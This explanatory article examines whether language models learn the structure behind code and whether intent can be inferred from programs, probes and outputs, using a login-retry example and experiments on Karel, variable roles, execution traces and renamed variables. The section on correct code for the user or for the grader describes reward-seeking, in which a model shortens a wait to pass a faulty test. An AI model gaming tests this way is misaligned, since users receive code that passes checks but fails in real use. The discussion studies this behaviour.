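# Learning the structure of tasks, and inferring intent from code and model outputs

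## What does it mean to learn a task's structure or to infer intent?

A large language model is a computer system that produces text, including program code, by predicting which word or symbol comes next. Its developers train it on text people have written, including textbooks, forum threads, news stories and many programs. Each text is the product of an earlier process, such as someone doing a sum, following the rules of a programming language, or worrying about a server.

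Here, a task's structure means the states, rules and steps that generate correct outputs. One question is whether a model trained on a task's outputs learns this structure or only surface patterns that tend to accompany correct outputs. Intent means the goal an agent is pursuing with an output, together with the beliefs that make the output seem to serve that goal. A second question is how far an observer can infer this intent from code alone or from a model's outputs alone.

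### Five things to know about a program

Suppose a company's software logs in to a partner's server, and the login sometimes fails. Somebody has written this to deal with the failures:

```python
def retry_login(session):
    time.sleep(37)
    return session.log_in()
```

The function waits 37 seconds and tries again. No comment explains the number. A reader might want to know any of five things about it:

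- its text, the characters in the file, including names such as `retry_login` that a programmer could replace throughout without changing what happens;
- its behaviour, which is 37 seconds of nothing followed by a login attempt;
- the algorithm that produces the behaviour, here a single long pause, though a loop that checked the clock every second and stopped at 37 would look the same from the partner's side;
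- its specification, a statement of what the function should do, which it may or may not satisfy ("never try again during a lock" is one candidate, "leave at least half a minute between attempts" is another);
- the author's reasons for writing it this way.

In computer science, a program's semantics is what the program computes when it runs, as defined by the rules of its language. It doesn't depend on names or comments, and it doesn't include the author's reasons for writing the code.

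Philosophers of computing make similar distinctions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *The Philosophy of Computer Science* presents a hierarchy, due to Primiero, that runs from intention through specification, algorithm and source code to machine code and physical execution. Each level sets the standard of correctness for the one below it and can be realized there in many ways. For example, many specifications could satisfy one intention, and many algorithms could satisfy one specification. A programmer chooses among these options at each step down the hierarchy, and someone reading the program has to work back up without seeing the options the programmer rejected.

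Most of the steps can be checked in some way. Mathematicians can prove that a program satisfies a formal specification, and engineers can test the running machine. But according to the encyclopedia entry, verifying the top step, from what the clients intended to the specification, would require access to their mental states. The physical machine is not enough to determine its intended function either. A phone with a call-blocking app blocks calls and also warms up during a long conversation, and its physical capacities alone do not show which is the function and which is a side effect. Even a single electronic gate can compute "and" or "or" depending on which voltage the engineer has chosen to label "true".

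### Why the reasons matter

At least three histories could have produced exactly this login code. The partner's server may lock an account for 36 seconds after a refused login, and the author added a second to be safe. Or the author may have guessed the number because connections sometimes dropped, which does not trigger the lock, and about half a minute seemed long enough for the line to recover. Or an engineer may have added the pause while debugging, to have time to read the log between attempts, and forgotten to remove it.

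Nobody can tell these histories apart by running the function, no matter how many times they run it. This is called underdetermination, which means that the evidence fits several incompatible explanations equally well.

Suppose the partner announces that the lock will last 60 seconds from Monday. If the 37 was based on the lock, the maintainer should change it to 61, and until then retries will keep hitting locked accounts. If it was a guess about dropped connections, the maintainer should leave it alone. If it was left over from debugging, the maintainer should delete the line whether or not the lock changes. A maintainer who doesn't know the reason could change it to 61 anyway and probably break nothing. But if the number was a guess or a leftover, users would then wait a minute for no reason, and the next maintainer would find the number even harder to explain.

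Knowing the reasons for a behaviour lets us decide what should happen when circumstances change, which we can't do from a perfect record of the behaviour alone. The computer scientist Peter Naur argued in 1985 that programmers need a theory of their program for roughly this purpose.

It helps to write down what the user wants in a form that a machine can check. *Intent Formalization* (2026) uses that term for the problem of automatically translating informal user intent into checkable specifications. These range from ordinary tests, through contracts that a computer checks as the code runs, to logical conditions that a verifier proves for every possible input. The difficulty is then choosing the right specification. One test for the login function might require a gap of at least 37 seconds between attempts. Another might require that no attempt reach the server during a lock. If the lock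 lasts 36 seconds, the function passes both tests today, but on Monday it will pass only the first. To choose between the tests, someone must already know what the wait is for.

### How a language model is trained

Language models are neural networks, which consist of layers of simple processing units joined by connections. The strengths of these connections are called weights. Developers set the weights through training rather than by hand. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the stages of this process, and the two that matter here are pre-training and post-training.

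In pre-training, software cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position, the network assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The training procedure then adjusts the weights slightly to make the token that did come next more probable. The penalty for each prediction, called the loss, is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the network gave to the actual token. With natural logarithms, the loss is about 0.7 when *p* is 1/2 and about 4.6 when *p* is 1/100. Developers repeat this process over billions or trillions of examples.

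Suppose one of those examples is the login function, and the network has reached the opening bracket after `time.sleep`. A network that has learned only programmers' common habits will spread its probability over round numbers like 5, 10, 30 and 60, and give almost none to 37. To do better, it has to use other information, such as a note forty lines earlier that the partner locks accounts for 36 seconds, together with the idea that a careful programmer waits slightly longer than the lock lasts. In that document, the author's reason for choosing the number helps predict the text.

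Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) make this argument in general form in *The Persona Selection Model*. They argue that a model needs the algorithm for multi-digit multiplication to continue a worked solution of 347 × 28, and the rules of chess to continue many different chess games. Continuing a story in which a man is asked to recommend an old colleague for a job he secretly wants himself requires some model of what both characters believe and intend. Yudkowsky (2023) goes further in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*. He argues that anything a person makes up counts as human text, whereas a predictor has to predict what a particular person was about to write. He describes the predictor's target, in a phrase borrowed from the AI researcher Ilya Sutskever, as "the causal processes of which the text is a shadow".

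These arguments concern what would lower the loss, and they do not establish what training produces. Yudkowsky's first example illustrates the difference. The internet probably contains a list of large numbers, each followed by its two prime factors. Predicting that list perfectly would require factoring the numbers, which Yudkowsky grants the model will not manage if the primes are at all large. Some readers objected that the essay shows that the training task is prediction, then concludes without further argument that the trained network is a predictor and not an imitator or a simulator. The objection seems fair, because a task can favour learning the underlying process while a network relies on something simpler, such as memorized common products or popular chess openings. Experiments are needed to find out how often this happens.

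Post-training follows pre-training and turns a general predictor into something more like an assistant. It includes further training on chosen examples and reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model produces outputs, each output receives a score called the reward, and the training procedure adjusts the weights to make higher-scoring actions more likely. This changes the model's policy, which is the rule by which an agent chooses an action in each situation. The grader is the automatic process that scores outputs in training or testing. Sometimes the reward reflects human preferences. For mathematics and code, developers can often use a grader that checks the work directly, for instance by running the program against a set of tests.

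A grader of that sort sees whether the code passes. Any route to passing code earns the same reward.

### Correct code, for the user or for the grader

Suppose a user asks a model for the retry function, explains the 36-second lock, and gets correct code. The model may have written that code because the user wants logins that work, or because it expected a grader to run tests and reward a pass. Researchers call the second disposition reward-seeking. Both motives lead to the same three lines as long as the tests match what the user wants.

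The two motives lead to different behaviour when a test is wrong. If a faulty test requires the function to return within ten seconds, a model pursuing the user's goal keeps the 37-second wait and fails, while a model pursuing the reward shortens the wait, passes, and gives the user a function that keeps running into locked accounts. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, an essay on how training selects among motives, discusses a similar coding agent whose reward is the number of tests passed plus a score from a second model. An agent that wants to pass only the correct tests does not earn the maximum reward, because it could score higher by passing the erroneous ones too. A follow-up post, *clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, explains that models that behave almost identically in training can behave very differently in deployment, when people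 use them for real work.

The original essay also allows that a model may have a patchwork of narrow motives and habits, each of which happened to work on some kind of training task. This is roughly like the pause left over from debugging. Such a model may have no ultimate goal for an observer to find.

People disagree about whether "motive" and "intent" are the right words for a neural network. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) distinguishes two approaches. Under the behavioural approach, people may attribute intentions to a system wherever this helps explain and predict what it does. Under the mechanistic approach, researchers assume that goals correspond to distinct states inside the model, which they could then measure. The paper concludes that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. For the login example, a modest version of the idea is enough, in which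 a claim about intent is at least a claim about what the model would do if the tests, the lock or the user's wishes were different.

### What an observer can examine

A model's outputs are the most straightforward evidence about it. Many current models also write a chain of thought, which is reasoning text that comes before or between their actions. In the login case, the model might write that the lock lasts 36 seconds and that 37 is therefore safe. This is useful evidence about the reason for the number, but it is also text from the same network, so an observer can still ask what process produced it.

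Researchers with access to the network can also examine its activations, the large arrays of numbers it computes while processing an input. Activations differ from one input to the next, while the weights stay fixed once training ends. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) points out that researchers can both read and change these internal states, which is unusual compared with the study of brains. People who use a model through a company's website usually have no such access.

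The most common tool for reading activations is the probe, a small classifier trained to detect a chosen property. To build one for the login case, a researcher would record a model's activations as it processed many login programs, label the activations at each point by whether the account was locked there, and train the probe to predict the labels from the activations. If the probe works on programs it was not trained on, the activations carry information about the lock. However, a probe can be highly accurate even if the model does not use that information in its later computations, as *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) notes.

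To find out what the model uses, a researcher has to intervene, which means deliberately changing something and observing the result. An intervention can act on the model's input, its beliefs or its activations. The researcher could change the input by editing the note about the lock from 36 seconds to 60, then see whether the model now writes 61. They could change the model's beliefs by training it further on documents that describe a different grader. They could also overwrite the activations that the probe reads as "locked" and check whether the code changes. Barez and colleagues treat interventions as what separates describing a network from making causal claims about it, partly because two models may produce the same outputs from the same inputs in radically different ways.

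The researcher's problem has the same form as the network's problem in pre-training. To the extent that the network learns structure, it infers the process that generated its training text, which sometimes includes a programmer's reasons. The researcher tries to infer the process that generated the network's outputs. In both cases, different processes can produce the same result. What the network has learned also affects what the researcher can find. If it has learned only surface patterns, there is little intent to find, but if it has learned to represent people's goals, those representations are candidates for what drives its own behaviour. The researcher has the advantage of being able to change the 36 to a 60 and run the model again, whereas the network can't alter its pre-training text through its predictions.

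## Can a model learn what programs do from their text alone?

A network trained on the text of millions of programs, without ever running one, can predict what programmers tend to write before and after a line like `time.sleep(37)`. Linguists and computer scientists disagree about whether it could learn from this that the line makes the program wait. In 2020 and 2021 they argued about what is possible in principle. Experiments since then show that networks learn a good deal about what programs compute, though much of what they learn is inexact. It has been harder to show that networks use this information when they write code.

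### The argument that form is not enough

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, argued that a system trained only on form cannot learn meaning. They defined form as anything observable in language, such as marks on a page, and meaning as the relation between an expression and something outside language. An English expression is related to what the speaker intends to communicate, and a Java program is related to its semantics, the function from inputs to outputs that it computes when it runs.

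Bender and Koller imagined training a language model, for as long as anyone likes, on all the well-formed Java code on GitHub, with no compiler and no sample inputs or outputs, and then asking it to execute a program. They granted that this test is ridiculous and said that this was their point, because nothing in the training data connects a program to its result. Their example for English is an octopus that taps a telegraph cable between two islands. It learns to predict one islander's replies, but it could not build the coconut catapult that the other islander describes, because it does not know what "coconut" or "rope" refers to.

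One reply is that real code does not meet the condition. Code on GitHub includes unit tests, which are short programs that check other programs, and a line such as `x = 3; assert x == 3` puts code next to its result. Bender and Koller accepted that a learner could conceivably learn the meaning of Java from unit tests, but only if its developer had equipped it to identify and interpret them. They did not prove that a learner needs to be equipped this way.

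Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021) formalized the disagreement in *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*. Their learner can query an oracle, which is stronger than unit tests and reports whether any two expressions have the same value in any given piece of surrounding code. After finitely many queries about an expression, the learner must produce a representation of it. A second procedure, which cannot query the oracle, takes two representations and the surrounding code and decides whether the values are equal. The learner succeeds if these decisions are correct for every pair of expressions, in any surrounding code, for every language in a given class.

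A learner can succeed when each expression has the same value wherever it is valid, a property that Merrill and colleagues call strong transparency. For example, `2 + 6` is 8 everywhere in simple arithmetic. The learner goes through all possible strings in a fixed order, asks the oracle whether each one equals the target expression, and returns the position of the first match. Two expressions get the same number exactly when they have the same value, as `2 + 6` and `8` do. The search always ends because the target is itself one of the strings.

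Python is not strongly transparent, since `x` can be 3 in one place and 5 in another. For languages like this, the proof of impossibility uses a family of tiny programs:

```python
def leq():
    return 37 < M
print(leq())
```

The other programs are the same as this one, except that each has a different number in place of 37. `M` always stands for the same value *m*, which may be infinite and which the learner doesn't know. The learner has to represent `leq()` and `True` in a way that shows when they are equal. If *m* is infinite, the oracle answers "equal" every time. The learner stops after finitely many questions, so some number *N* is the largest it has asked about. It would have received the same answers if *m* were *N* + 1, but then `leq()` would be false for every number above *N*. The learner produces the same representations in both cases, so it is wrong in one of them.

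The theorem concerns learning without any errors over infinitely many contexts. Merrill and colleagues point out that if the numbers have an upper limit, binary search finds *m* quickly. A limit of one million would take about 20 questions. They left an approximate version of the theorem to future work. So the theorem rules out a guarantee of perfect learning, but a network could still learn a useful approximation from ordinary code. They added that the same limit on learning would apply if the oracle reported speakers' intents instead of the values of expressions.

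Context-dependence makes learning harder in practice. *Transparency Helps Reveal When Language Models Learn Meaning* (2022) trained models only on expressions from a strongly transparent logic language. The models could consistently compare and evaluate the expressions, but they did substantially worse with a version of the language that differed only in lacking transparency.

### Filling in a missing operator

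In *Towards Understanding What Code Language Models Learned*, Ahmed, Yu and colleagues (2023) came closer to the Java thought experiment. They tested models that fill in blanked-out tokens on ordinary Java functions, with no information about outputs. They hid a comparison operator such as `==` and asked the model to restore it. Then they rewrote the function to do the same thing with a different operator. For example, if they swapped the two branches of an `if` statement, `==` had to become `!=`. A model that had learned only which operator programmers usually write in such a place would tend to give the same answer both times.

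The test used 1,425 examples of swapped branches. GraphCodeBERT restored 88.0% of the original operators and 68.3% of the new ones, and got both right in 65.2% of cases. RoBERTa, a similar model trained on natural language, got both right in only 1.9%. Guessing operators in proportion to how often they occur never exceeded 38% accuracy in 1,000 simulated runs. Memorization doesn't explain the result either, because in the 55% of examples where neither version of the condition appeared in the training data, GraphCodeBERT still got both right 53% of the time.

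GraphCodeBERT had some help from its training, which included information about how data flows between variables. CodeBERT, which trained without that information, got both versions right in 59.0% of cases. The errors suggest that the models handled comparisons only approximately. When a `<` should have become `>=`, they sometimes wrote `>`, which differs from `>=` only when the two sides are equal. That error could change whether a login function sends a retry at exactly 36 seconds.

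### A robot on a grid

These tests concern outputs, but Jin and Rinard (2024), in *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*, looked inside a network for the states a program passes through as it runs. They used Karel, a teaching language whose programs steer a robot around a grid. Their version had an 8 × 8 grid with obstacles and markers, and five instructions: `move`, `turnRight`, `turnLeft`, `putMarker` and `pickMarker`. It had no loops or conditions, so each instruction produced exactly one new state.

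They generated 500,000 random programs of six to ten instructions and ran each one on five random starting grids. Each training text contained the five starting grids and five final grids, followed by the program. The text never showed where the robot was between two instructions. They then trained a network with 350 million parameters from scratch, using ordinary next-token prediction. To test it, they gave it the starting and final grids of 10,000 new tasks and asked for a program that turned each starting grid into its final grid. By the end of training, 92.4% of its programs were correct.

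Jin and Rinard's experiment is closer to Bender and Koller's unit-test case than to their thought experiment with Java code alone, because every program comes with inputs and outputs. Bender and Koller thought a learner would need special equipment in the unit-test case, but Jin and Rinard's network had none.

The network seems to have learned what programs look like before it learned what they do. In the first half of training, its programs were repetitive, and at one point it wrote nine `pickMarker` instructions regardless of the task. Accuracy stayed around 10%. Between 50% and 75% of the way through training, the programs became much more varied, but accuracy rose only to 25%. In the last quarter, variety stayed roughly constant and accuracy climbed above 90%.

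Jin and Rinard saved the network's activations as it wrote each instruction, and separately ran the unfinished program to find the robot's true state. They trained probes to read three facts from the activations: the robot's direction, its position relative to the start, and whether it faced an obstacle. At the end of training, the geometric mean of the three accuracies was 63.2% for a linear probe and 82.3% for a two-layer neural network. Over the second half of training, these scores and the share of correct programs rose together and were strongly correlated (R² = 0.90 for the linear probe).

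However, the probe is trained on the correct states, so it might have learned to execute the instructions itself, using activations that record only the starting grids and the instructions so far. To test this, Jin and Rinard kept the network, its activations and its programs, but changed what the instructions meant. In one version they swapped left and right turns. In another they reassigned all five instructions, so that `turnRight` moved the robot forward and `move` turned it left. They re-ran every program under the new rules and trained new probes to read the new states from the old activations. If the activations held only a record of the grids and instructions, the probes should have learned the new rules as easily as the original ones.

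| Probe | Original meanings | Left and right exchanged | All five reassigned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 63.2% | 57.3% | 53.1% |
| One-layer network | 79.1% | 76.7% | 66.7% |
| Two-layer network | 82.3% | 80.6% | 76.1% |

Every score fell, and the scores fell further when the new rules had less in common with the old ones. This is good evidence that the network represents something about the robot's actual state. But the two-layer probe still reached 76.1% under rules that the network had never trained on, so a powerful probe can evidently work out much of the answer itself.

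Jin and Rinard also trained probes to predict where the robot would be after instructions that the network had not yet written, and suggested that the results show "a notion of intent". The evidence for this is weak. Two instructions ahead, the best probe scored 77.3%, against 75.6% for assuming that the robot's current state would not change. One instruction ahead, that assumption scored 83.9% and the probe only 79.2%. Even a clear result would have shown only that the network plans its next instructions, not that it has a goal.

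The Karel experiment supports the claim that the activations contain information about program states. Whether the network uses this information to choose instructions and whether the information is exact are separate questions. Later work, mostly on larger models, is relevant to all three.

### What variables do in ordinary code

Karel programs are short and have no variables. Vasson, Ognev and colleagues (2026), in *Do LMs Know What Variables Do?*, studied code that people wrote for real projects. They asked whether models represent a variable's role, meaning the pattern its values follow as a program runs. Their eleven roles come from Jorma Sajaniemi's work on the psychology of programming. In a program that keeps trying to log in, the variable that counts attempts is a stepper, a running total of the measured delays is a gatherer, the longest delay so far is a most-wanted holder, and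 a variable that changes once, when the login succeeds, is a one-way flag. The other roles are:

- fixed value, which stays the same after it is set;
- walker, which moves through a data structure;
- follower, which tracks another variable, for instance by keeping its previous value;
- most-recent holder, which keeps the latest value encountered;
- container, which stores elements that the program can add or remove;
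- organizer, which only reorders its elements;
- temporary, which holds data briefly.

The researchers wrote rules to label these roles automatically in 126,926 files in C, C++, JavaScript, Python and Ruby. In a human check of 660 variables, 85.5% of the roles the rules assigned were correct, but the rules missed about a third of the roles people saw. The labels were least reliable for most-recent holders.

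Vasson and colleagues then trained probes on five models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, with 2 to 12 billion parameters. They tested the probes on 4,238 pairs of similar variables, one labelled with the role and one not. The probes had an average precision of 0.90, where 0.50 is chance. For comparison, they also trained one simple classifier on the characters in the variable's name and another on the characters in the code leading up to it. The probes beat both classifiers for every role in every model, though sometimes only slightly. For most-wanted holders, for example, the probes scored 0.95 and the code classifier 0.90.

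The probes did not rely mainly on variable names. In a subset of the pairs, the researchers replaced the variable's name with a neutral one. A probe then gave the higher score to a variable with the role about 88% of the time, compared with 72% for the code classifier and 49% for the name classifier.

A harder test used 1,698 pairs in which an edit removed a variable's role but kept its name, for example by deleting the comparison that makes the variable keep the longest delay. The probes ranked the original above the edited version in 81% to 88% of pairs, against 75% for the code classifier. But when the probes had to detect the role using thresholds chosen beforehand, they still assigned the old role to 68% to 71% of the edited variables. The activations usually moved in the right direction after an edit, but often not far enough to cross the threshold, so the probes are decent for comparing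 two versions of a program but poor for deciding what a variable does in a single version.

The probes' accuracy also depended on where in the code the researchers read the activations. The probes could hardly distinguish the original from the edited version using activations at the variable's name, but they ranked 79% to 92% of pairs correctly using activations at the end of the statement. This makes sense for a model that processes text from left to right, since the expression that determines a variable's new value often comes after its name.

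### Whether models use what a probe can read

Vasson and colleagues tested whether these representations affect the code that models write by changing the activations of three Gemma models while the models solved short Python problems. They mostly used directions found by a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites activations as a sum of many features, only a few of which are active at once. They added a role's feature to make that role appear in the program, or removed the feature to make the role disappear.

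Steering repaired one program by Gemma 3 4B, which had written only `return 0`. With the most-wanted-holder feature added, the model wrote a working search for the most frequent item. In another case, Gemma 2 2B had correctly checked whether one string contained another, but under steering it checked whether the two were equal, and the program failed two of three tests.

Adding a feature seldom produced the role. Removing one from the largest model, Gemma 3 12B, made the role disappear in 131 of 187 cases, but only 15 of those programs passed their tests. For the two smaller models, the counts were 2 passing programs out of 91 cases and 4 out of 109. Role changes in passing programs were only 1 to 4 percentage points more common than with random directions, and the uncertainty intervals included zero, so much of the effect may have come from generally disrupting the model. Models may still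 use variable roles, because the information may be spread over many features. A single feature also predicted a variable's role much less accurately than a full probe.

A different method tests whether a model's later layers can use an answer that a probe can already read. In *From Brewing into Resolution*, Chen, Guo and colleagues (2026) gave models short Python programs whose answers were single digits. They trained a probe on each layer to find where the correct digit first became readable. They also copied each layer's activations into a second run of the same model, whose prompt contained the question but not the code, and let the remaining layers finish. If the model then output the correct digit, those layers could use the copied information.

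In the main model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, answers became readable an average of 10.7 layers before they became usable, a gap of about 38% of the model's depth. Across 16 models, the average gap ranged from 24% to 42% of depth. Chen and colleagues also compared programs containing a loop with equivalent programs that had every step written out. Answers became readable at similar depths in both, and the differences arose later, as the answers progressed towards a usable form. So a successful probe can be reading information that the model cannot yet use.

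With real code, it is uncertain whether models even represent the values of variables. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) ran Python programs from two standard benchmarks and trained probes on four code models to read a variable's final value. The probes did about three times as well as guessing from the whole vocabulary of values, but no better than guessing among the values already present, which would be right about 31% of the time. A causal test was also inconclusive. If models use the content, inserting wrong content should harm their answers. It did in all 18 runs on synthetic tasks, but on real code it improved the answers of every model tested.

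### Training on program runs

Developers can also include records of program runs in the training text. Meta's 32-billion-parameter Code World Model was trained partly on such records, called execution traces, which alternate between the line being run and the values of the program's variables afterwards. After `attempts = attempts + 1`, a trace might show `{"attempts": 3}`. *Towards a Neural Debugger for Python* (Beck, Gehring and colleagues, 2026) reports that the traces came from more than 120 million functions, along with software repositories and solutions to programming contests. The argument about bare code doesn't apply to this model, because its data contain the intermediate states that Jin and Rinard left out. The survey *Beyond the Autoregressive Horizon* (2026) describes experiments in which data of this kind improved performance on other coding tasks.

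The resulting models simulate programs well but imperfectly. In *Debugging Code World Models*, Rahmani (2026) found that Code World Model predicted the correct output for 85.0% of the short Python functions in the CruxEval benchmark and 91.4% of those in the HumanEval benchmark. In a controlled test, Rahmani nested simple functions five deep. The model made no errors on ten examples each of numbers, lists and five other kinds of data, but its accuracy on strings of text fell from 75% at two levels of nesting to 25% at five.

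Rahmani had kept only string functions that the model could handle individually, with an average accuracy of 95.3%. If errors at each level were independent, accuracy at five levels should be about 79%, so nesting itself causes additional errors. Rahmani attributes this to tokenization. The characters `-.` form one token by themselves, but that token doesn't occur in the sequence for `a-.-.b`, so a model asked to split the text at `-.` has no matching token to find. This failure has little to do with the rules of Python, which suggests that a model can learn a language's semantics fairly well and still get particular programs wrong.

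Beck and colleagues further trained Code World Model to follow the commands of a debugger, a tool that lets programmers pause a program and inspect its variables. The model could then jump ahead to a chosen line without writing out every step. It predicted the next state correctly more than 90% of the time for the main forward commands, and most of its errors were in the values of variables rather than in which line would run next. They also trained it to run programs backwards, from an output to the inputs. Even a perfect model could not always recover the original input, because many inputs can lead to the same output.

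Whether a model learns to track a program's state depends partly on how often the trace shows that state. In *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs*, Siems, Grazzi and colleagues (2026) wrote a shell game as Python commands. Lines such as `a, b, c = b, c, a` shuffled the variables, and occasional `print` statements revealed some of their values. They trained a small Transformer, the type of network behind most current language models, on sequences of 64 commands. Its accuracy dropped as the `print` statements became rarer, and it never learned to follow complete reshuffles of five variables.

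DeltaNet, a network that updates a running state as it processes each token, learned the same task and kept succeeding on sequences longer than those it had trained on. This only worked in a version whose updates could reverse the sign of part of the stored state. Siems and colleagues traced the ability to one component of one layer. Restricting that component's updates sharply reduced accuracy, while restricting any of the others in the layer made no difference. This is direct evidence that, for this small task, a network uses the state it tracks.

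Code World Model is also a Transformer, but its traces show the full state after every line, so it has to work out only one step at a time. When Rahmani supplied the correct next command at each step, the model still tracked a similar shell game with 90% accuracy after 128 steps. Without this help, its accuracy collapsed after 64 steps, mostly because it wrote a wrong command and continued from there.

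The text of a real program often doesn't determine its next state. Siems and colleagues give random choices and calls to outside services as examples. Whether `session.log_in()` succeeds depends on a server outside the program, so the most a model can learn from the text is how likely each outcome is.

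## How far do models rely on names rather than structure?

If a programmer renamed everything the login function defines for itself, it would still wait 37 seconds and try again:

```python
def f1(v1):
    time.sleep(37)
    return v1.log_in()
```

`time.sleep` and `log_in` keep their names because they are defined elsewhere, but a reader can no longer see that this is a second attempt.

*When Names Disappear* (Le, Pham and colleagues, 2025) describes code as having two channels: the operations, which determine what the program computes, and the names and comments, from which a reader learns what it is for. Names and comments can also record the reasons for a choice. If the programmer had stored the 37 in a variable, the program would behave the same whether it was called `LOCK_PLUS_ONE`, `RECONNECT_DELAY` or `DEBUG_PAUSE`, but each name would suggest a different reason for the value. Nothing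 checks that such names are accurate, though, so a variable can still be called `LOCK_PLUS_ONE` long after the lock has changed.

Researchers can test how much a model relies on names by renaming everything in the code and seeing where its performance drops. The meaning of a drop depends on whether the answer could still be found in the code without the original names.

### Describing what a program is for

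Le, Pham and colleagues replaced the names in code with numbered placeholders such as `var1`, strings of look-alike characters, terms from an unrelated field such as medicine, or names that imply the wrong behaviour, such as `compute_max` for a function that adds numbers.

One example is a Python class that implements Minesweeper. With the original names, which include `MinesweeperGame`, `sweep` and `check_won`, GPT-4o identified the game and described how a player wins. With the names changed, it described the code line by line as updates to a grid and neighbouring cells, and never identified the game.

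They then asked four models to summarize code from two benchmarks. ClassEval contains classes with descriptive names, and LiveCodeBench contains solutions to programming-competition problems. GPT-4o scored each summary by comparing it with a reference summary, and the researchers converted the scores to a 0–100 scale.

| Model | ClassEval classes, original | Renamed | Competition code, original | Renamed |
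|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87.3 | 58.7 | 73.4 | 70.1 |
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 87.2 | 72.1 | 87.7 | 82.1 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 87.7 | 76.7 | 83.6 | 78.4 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 86.2 | 66.4 | 77.5 | 78.2 |

Renaming lowered scores for whole classes by 11 to 29 points but hardly changed scores for competition code. It removes less information from competition code, where variable names have a median length of about two characters, compared with about eight in ClassEval. Competition algorithms are also often recognizable without names. For example, renaming did not change how the models described a function that turns a string into a palindrome.

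These models date from 2024 and 2025, and stronger ones have appeared since. GPT-4o also judged its own summaries, which may have biased the results in its favour, but it still had the largest fall.

The models may have understood the renamed classes even when their summaries scored poorly. The judge rewarded agreement with a reference summary, so an accurate account of the grid updates would lose marks for leaving out the game. Sometimes the structure doesn't reveal the purpose at all. A function that multiplies pairs of numbers and adds the results might compute an invoice total or the work done by a series of forces, and no reader could tell which from `v1 * v2`. That explanation is weaker for Minesweeper, because a grid with hidden mines and counts of neighbouring mines is distinctive enough that someone who knew the game might well recognize it.

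*More Context, Mixed Results* (Queyrut, Schiavoni and colleagues, 2026) tests how well models can reconstruct names from structure. The researchers took methods from 51 recent Java projects, replaced the names of classes, methods and fields using obfuscators (tools that disguise code), and had three language models try to restore them. In the best setting, the models recovered the exact original name only 16.42% of the time. Exact matching is a harsh standard. In one example, a model wrote `getResource` for `getURL` and `logger` for `log`, which would serve a reader nearly as well. The example also shows that several names can fit the same structure, so even a perfect reader could not always recover the one the programmer chose.

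People also depend on names for this kind of question. *The Effect of Code Obfuscation on Human Program Comprehension* (Nguyen, Le and colleagues, 2026) describes how expert programmers use familiar names and patterns as "beacons" that suggest a program's overall purpose. Without beacons, programmers have to read statement by statement and build an interpretation from the details. GPT-4o's account of the renamed Minesweeper class closely resembles the first stage of that process.

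### Predicting what a program does

When the task is to predict a program's output, renaming removes nothing the model needs, because the operations and the input determine the answer. A fall in accuracy after renaming therefore does count against the model.

Hooda, Christodorescu and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Code Models Understand Programming Concepts?*, ran early experiments based on a similar idea, but with code completion. They took correct solutions to programming problems and made one change to each that preserved its behaviour. Then they removed part of both versions and asked ten models to complete them. Their measure, the average mutation effect, is the share of problems for which the completed code passed the tests for one version but not the other.

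On the easier problems, giving variables random names changed the outcome 24.6% of the time for the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 and 14.4% of the time for the 70-billion-parameter version. Swapping names among the variables changed it more often (29.1% and 19.8%), and reordering two independent statements changed it less often (13.5% and 5.5%). The measure counts changes in both directions, so it shows instability and not necessarily a loss of accuracy. The reordering result gives an idea of how much instability to expect from any harmless edit. For the larger model, changing names altered the outcome roughly three times as often as reordering did.

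Hooda and colleagues also found signs that models rely on common patterns. When they replaced `>` with `<=` and swapped the branches to match, the StarCoder model's accuracy fell by 16.9 percentage points, but the reverse change lowered it by only 1.5. In StarCoder's training data, `>` is 3.8 times as common as `<=`. Still, the models seem to have partly learned concepts such as control flow and data flow, because the outcome usually stayed the same after a change and larger models were generally more stable. The paper's conclusion that models lacked understanding of these concepts therefore seems too strong.

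Le, Pham and colleagues tested output prediction directly. On 96 of the more complex competition solutions, the models gave the correct output on the first attempt in these percentages of cases:

| Model | Original | Placeholders | Look-alikes | Unrelated field | Misleading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 82.9 | 75.5 | 68.7 | 72.1 | 82.3 |
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 99.3 | 94.5 | 88.4 | 89.7 | 93.8 |
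| DeepSeek V3 | 99.3 | 98.6 | 91.8 | 98.6 | 97.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 80.2 | 65.3 | 56.4 | 63.9 | 75.5 |

Misleading names did less damage than look-alike strings for every model. If models relied mainly on what names mean, misleading names should have done the most damage. Look-alikes carry no wrong meaning, but they make variables hard to tell apart. Le, Pham and colleagues take the falls as evidence that models use names as cues to memorized answers, but a good part of the fall may come from models confusing one variable with another. That is still a failure to execute the program, though a different one from relying too much on names.

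A second test, which changed the inputs so that the correct outputs changed too, gives better evidence of memorization. GPT-4o gave the old output in 13 of the competition samples with the original names, 5 with look-alike names and 2 with misleading names. For Llama 4 Maverick, the counts were 9, 5 and 3. DeepSeek V3 never gave the old output on competition code. Familiar names evidently sometimes trigger a remembered answer, but not often enough to explain most correct predictions.

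For comparison, Nguyen and colleagues asked 50 computer science undergraduates to predict the outputs of short Python and JavaScript functions. The students were right 40.46% of the time with the original variable names, 38.68% with meaningless names and 38.02% with misleading ones. With about 120 answers per version, these differences could easily be chance. Changing the names had a clearer effect on time, adding about a minute to the original average of 140 seconds. The researchers hid the function's name in every version, so the students never saw what was probably the best clue.

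### Newer models

Newer models differ widely in how well they handle renamed variables. *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro each predicted the outputs of 99.24% of the short Python functions in CruxEval. When the variables were renamed, Gemini 3 Pro still got 98.37% right, but GPT-5.2 fell to 75.75%. A near-perfect score on ordinary code therefore doesn't show how much a model relies on familiar variable names.

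GPT-5.2 seems to be sensitive to unfamiliar versions of the programs in general, rather than to names in particular. Its score fell almost as far, to 76.40%, when the researchers rewrote the code in other ways that preserved its meaning.

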